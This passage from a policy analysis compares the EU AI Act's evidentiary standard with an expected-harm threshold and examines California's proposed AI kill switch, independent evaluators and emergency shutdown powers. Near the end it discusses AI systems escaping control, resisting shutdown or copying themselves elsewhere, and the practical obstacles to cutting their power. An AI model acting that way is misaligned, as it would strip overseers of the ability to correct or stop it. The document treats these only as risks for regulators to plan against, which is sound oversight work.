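The standard differs from p* in two ways. First, it doesn't give a number, so officials may interpret it too strictly. If they took "serious concern" to mean a 20% probability that a system is unsafe, they would leave alone a system with a 19% probability, about four times the threshold in the running example. Second, the concern has to be substantiated, so a high prior may not be enough. A regulator that thinks 10% of such systems are unsafe should stop an untested one according to the formula, but under the AI Act it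 would probably have to gather evidence about that particular model first.

There is a good argument for asking for that evidence. People disagree widely about priors for AI, and a developer can challenge a test result in court much more easily than an official's general pessimism. Evaluating the system is also often the best action at 10%. But the system may remain on sale in the meantime. The Act does not clearly settle whether the Commission could restrict a model during an evaluation, before substantiating its concern. Yet in the earlier example, suspending the system during testing was the best choice over much of the range.

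The Commission's powers also mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, so it may not see a model until it is on sale. Before then, a developer can do a lot with the model, including using it to build the next one. California's confidential summaries address this earlier use, but the state cannot act on what they contain.

### California's proposal for emergency powers

California may soon go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for advice on stronger laws, including a "kill switch" for advanced models and independent evaluators inside the companies. In 2024, he had vetoed a bill with similar measures. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also set deadlines for two laws he had just signed. The state must publish criteria for organisations that want to verify the safety of AI systems by May 2027, and finish preparing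 a scheme for AI auditors by December 2027.

The agencies made their recommendations in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones: minimum safety standards written by the state, compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit AI systems that design their own successors. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, has not yet enacted any of them.

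In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes and supports a plan that would change both what the state sees and what it can do. Evaluators would get full access to people and information, and the state would receive their unredacted findings. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone was hurt, and most deadlines would fall from 15 days to two. Every quarter, developers would report how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

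CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state might assign evaluators to companies, which now choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. If the state assigned them, evaluators would have less to lose by reporting a bad result.

The proposals also move the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that they complied with the rules. If they couldn't, a court could forbid further development until they did. This makes blocking the default in such cases, so a test too weak to change anyone's beliefs would count against the developer, rather than in its favour as under SB 53. The change is easiest to defend where the prior is already above p*, and it gives developers a reason to invest in better tests. But it could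 keep safe systems out of use for a long time if nobody knows how to build a test good enough to clear them.

The state could use the shutdown power under a different condition, when danger was imminent and the company was not already acting. That is far stricter than the expected-harm rule would be for a brief stop. If a shutdown of a few days gives up 1% of the system's benefit and prevents all the harm, the rule's threshold is a 0.05% chance that the system is unsafe. A regulator acting exactly at that threshold would shut down about 2,000 safe systems for each unsafe one, which would be hard to defend to users even though the expected harm prevented would equal the benefit given up.

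*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make officials' use of emergency powers seem normal before any emergency has happened. The 2,000 false alarms illustrate this concern. A shutdown that seems minor to the official who orders it may cause serious disruption for hospitals or businesses that rely on the system, and officials may extend a brief order once it is in place. A legislature could limit this danger by making every order expire within days unless a court renewed it. The state would then need stronger evidence for a longer stop, as the formula also requires, because a longer stop gives up more of the benefit.

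An order is useful only to the extent that it prevents harm. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. They would first have to find the computers. Backup generators might then keep the system running, since on-site power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. If these obstacles meant a permanent stop prevented only a tenth of the harm, its threshold would rise from 4.8% to 33%.

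Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who may order a shutdown and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. California's plan partly addresses this. Each company would need a tested procedure for shutting down its own models, and an independent evaluator would check the procedure for ways it might fail, such as a model resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. This would help most with a system still on the company's own computers.

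The law may also come late. Wiblin expects companies to challenge it in court on grounds of free speech, California's reach beyond its borders and, for shutdowns, due process. A law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could put it into force at once with a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the standards, the independent checks, the incident reports and the shutdown power, but did not mention the cap on AI research done by AI.
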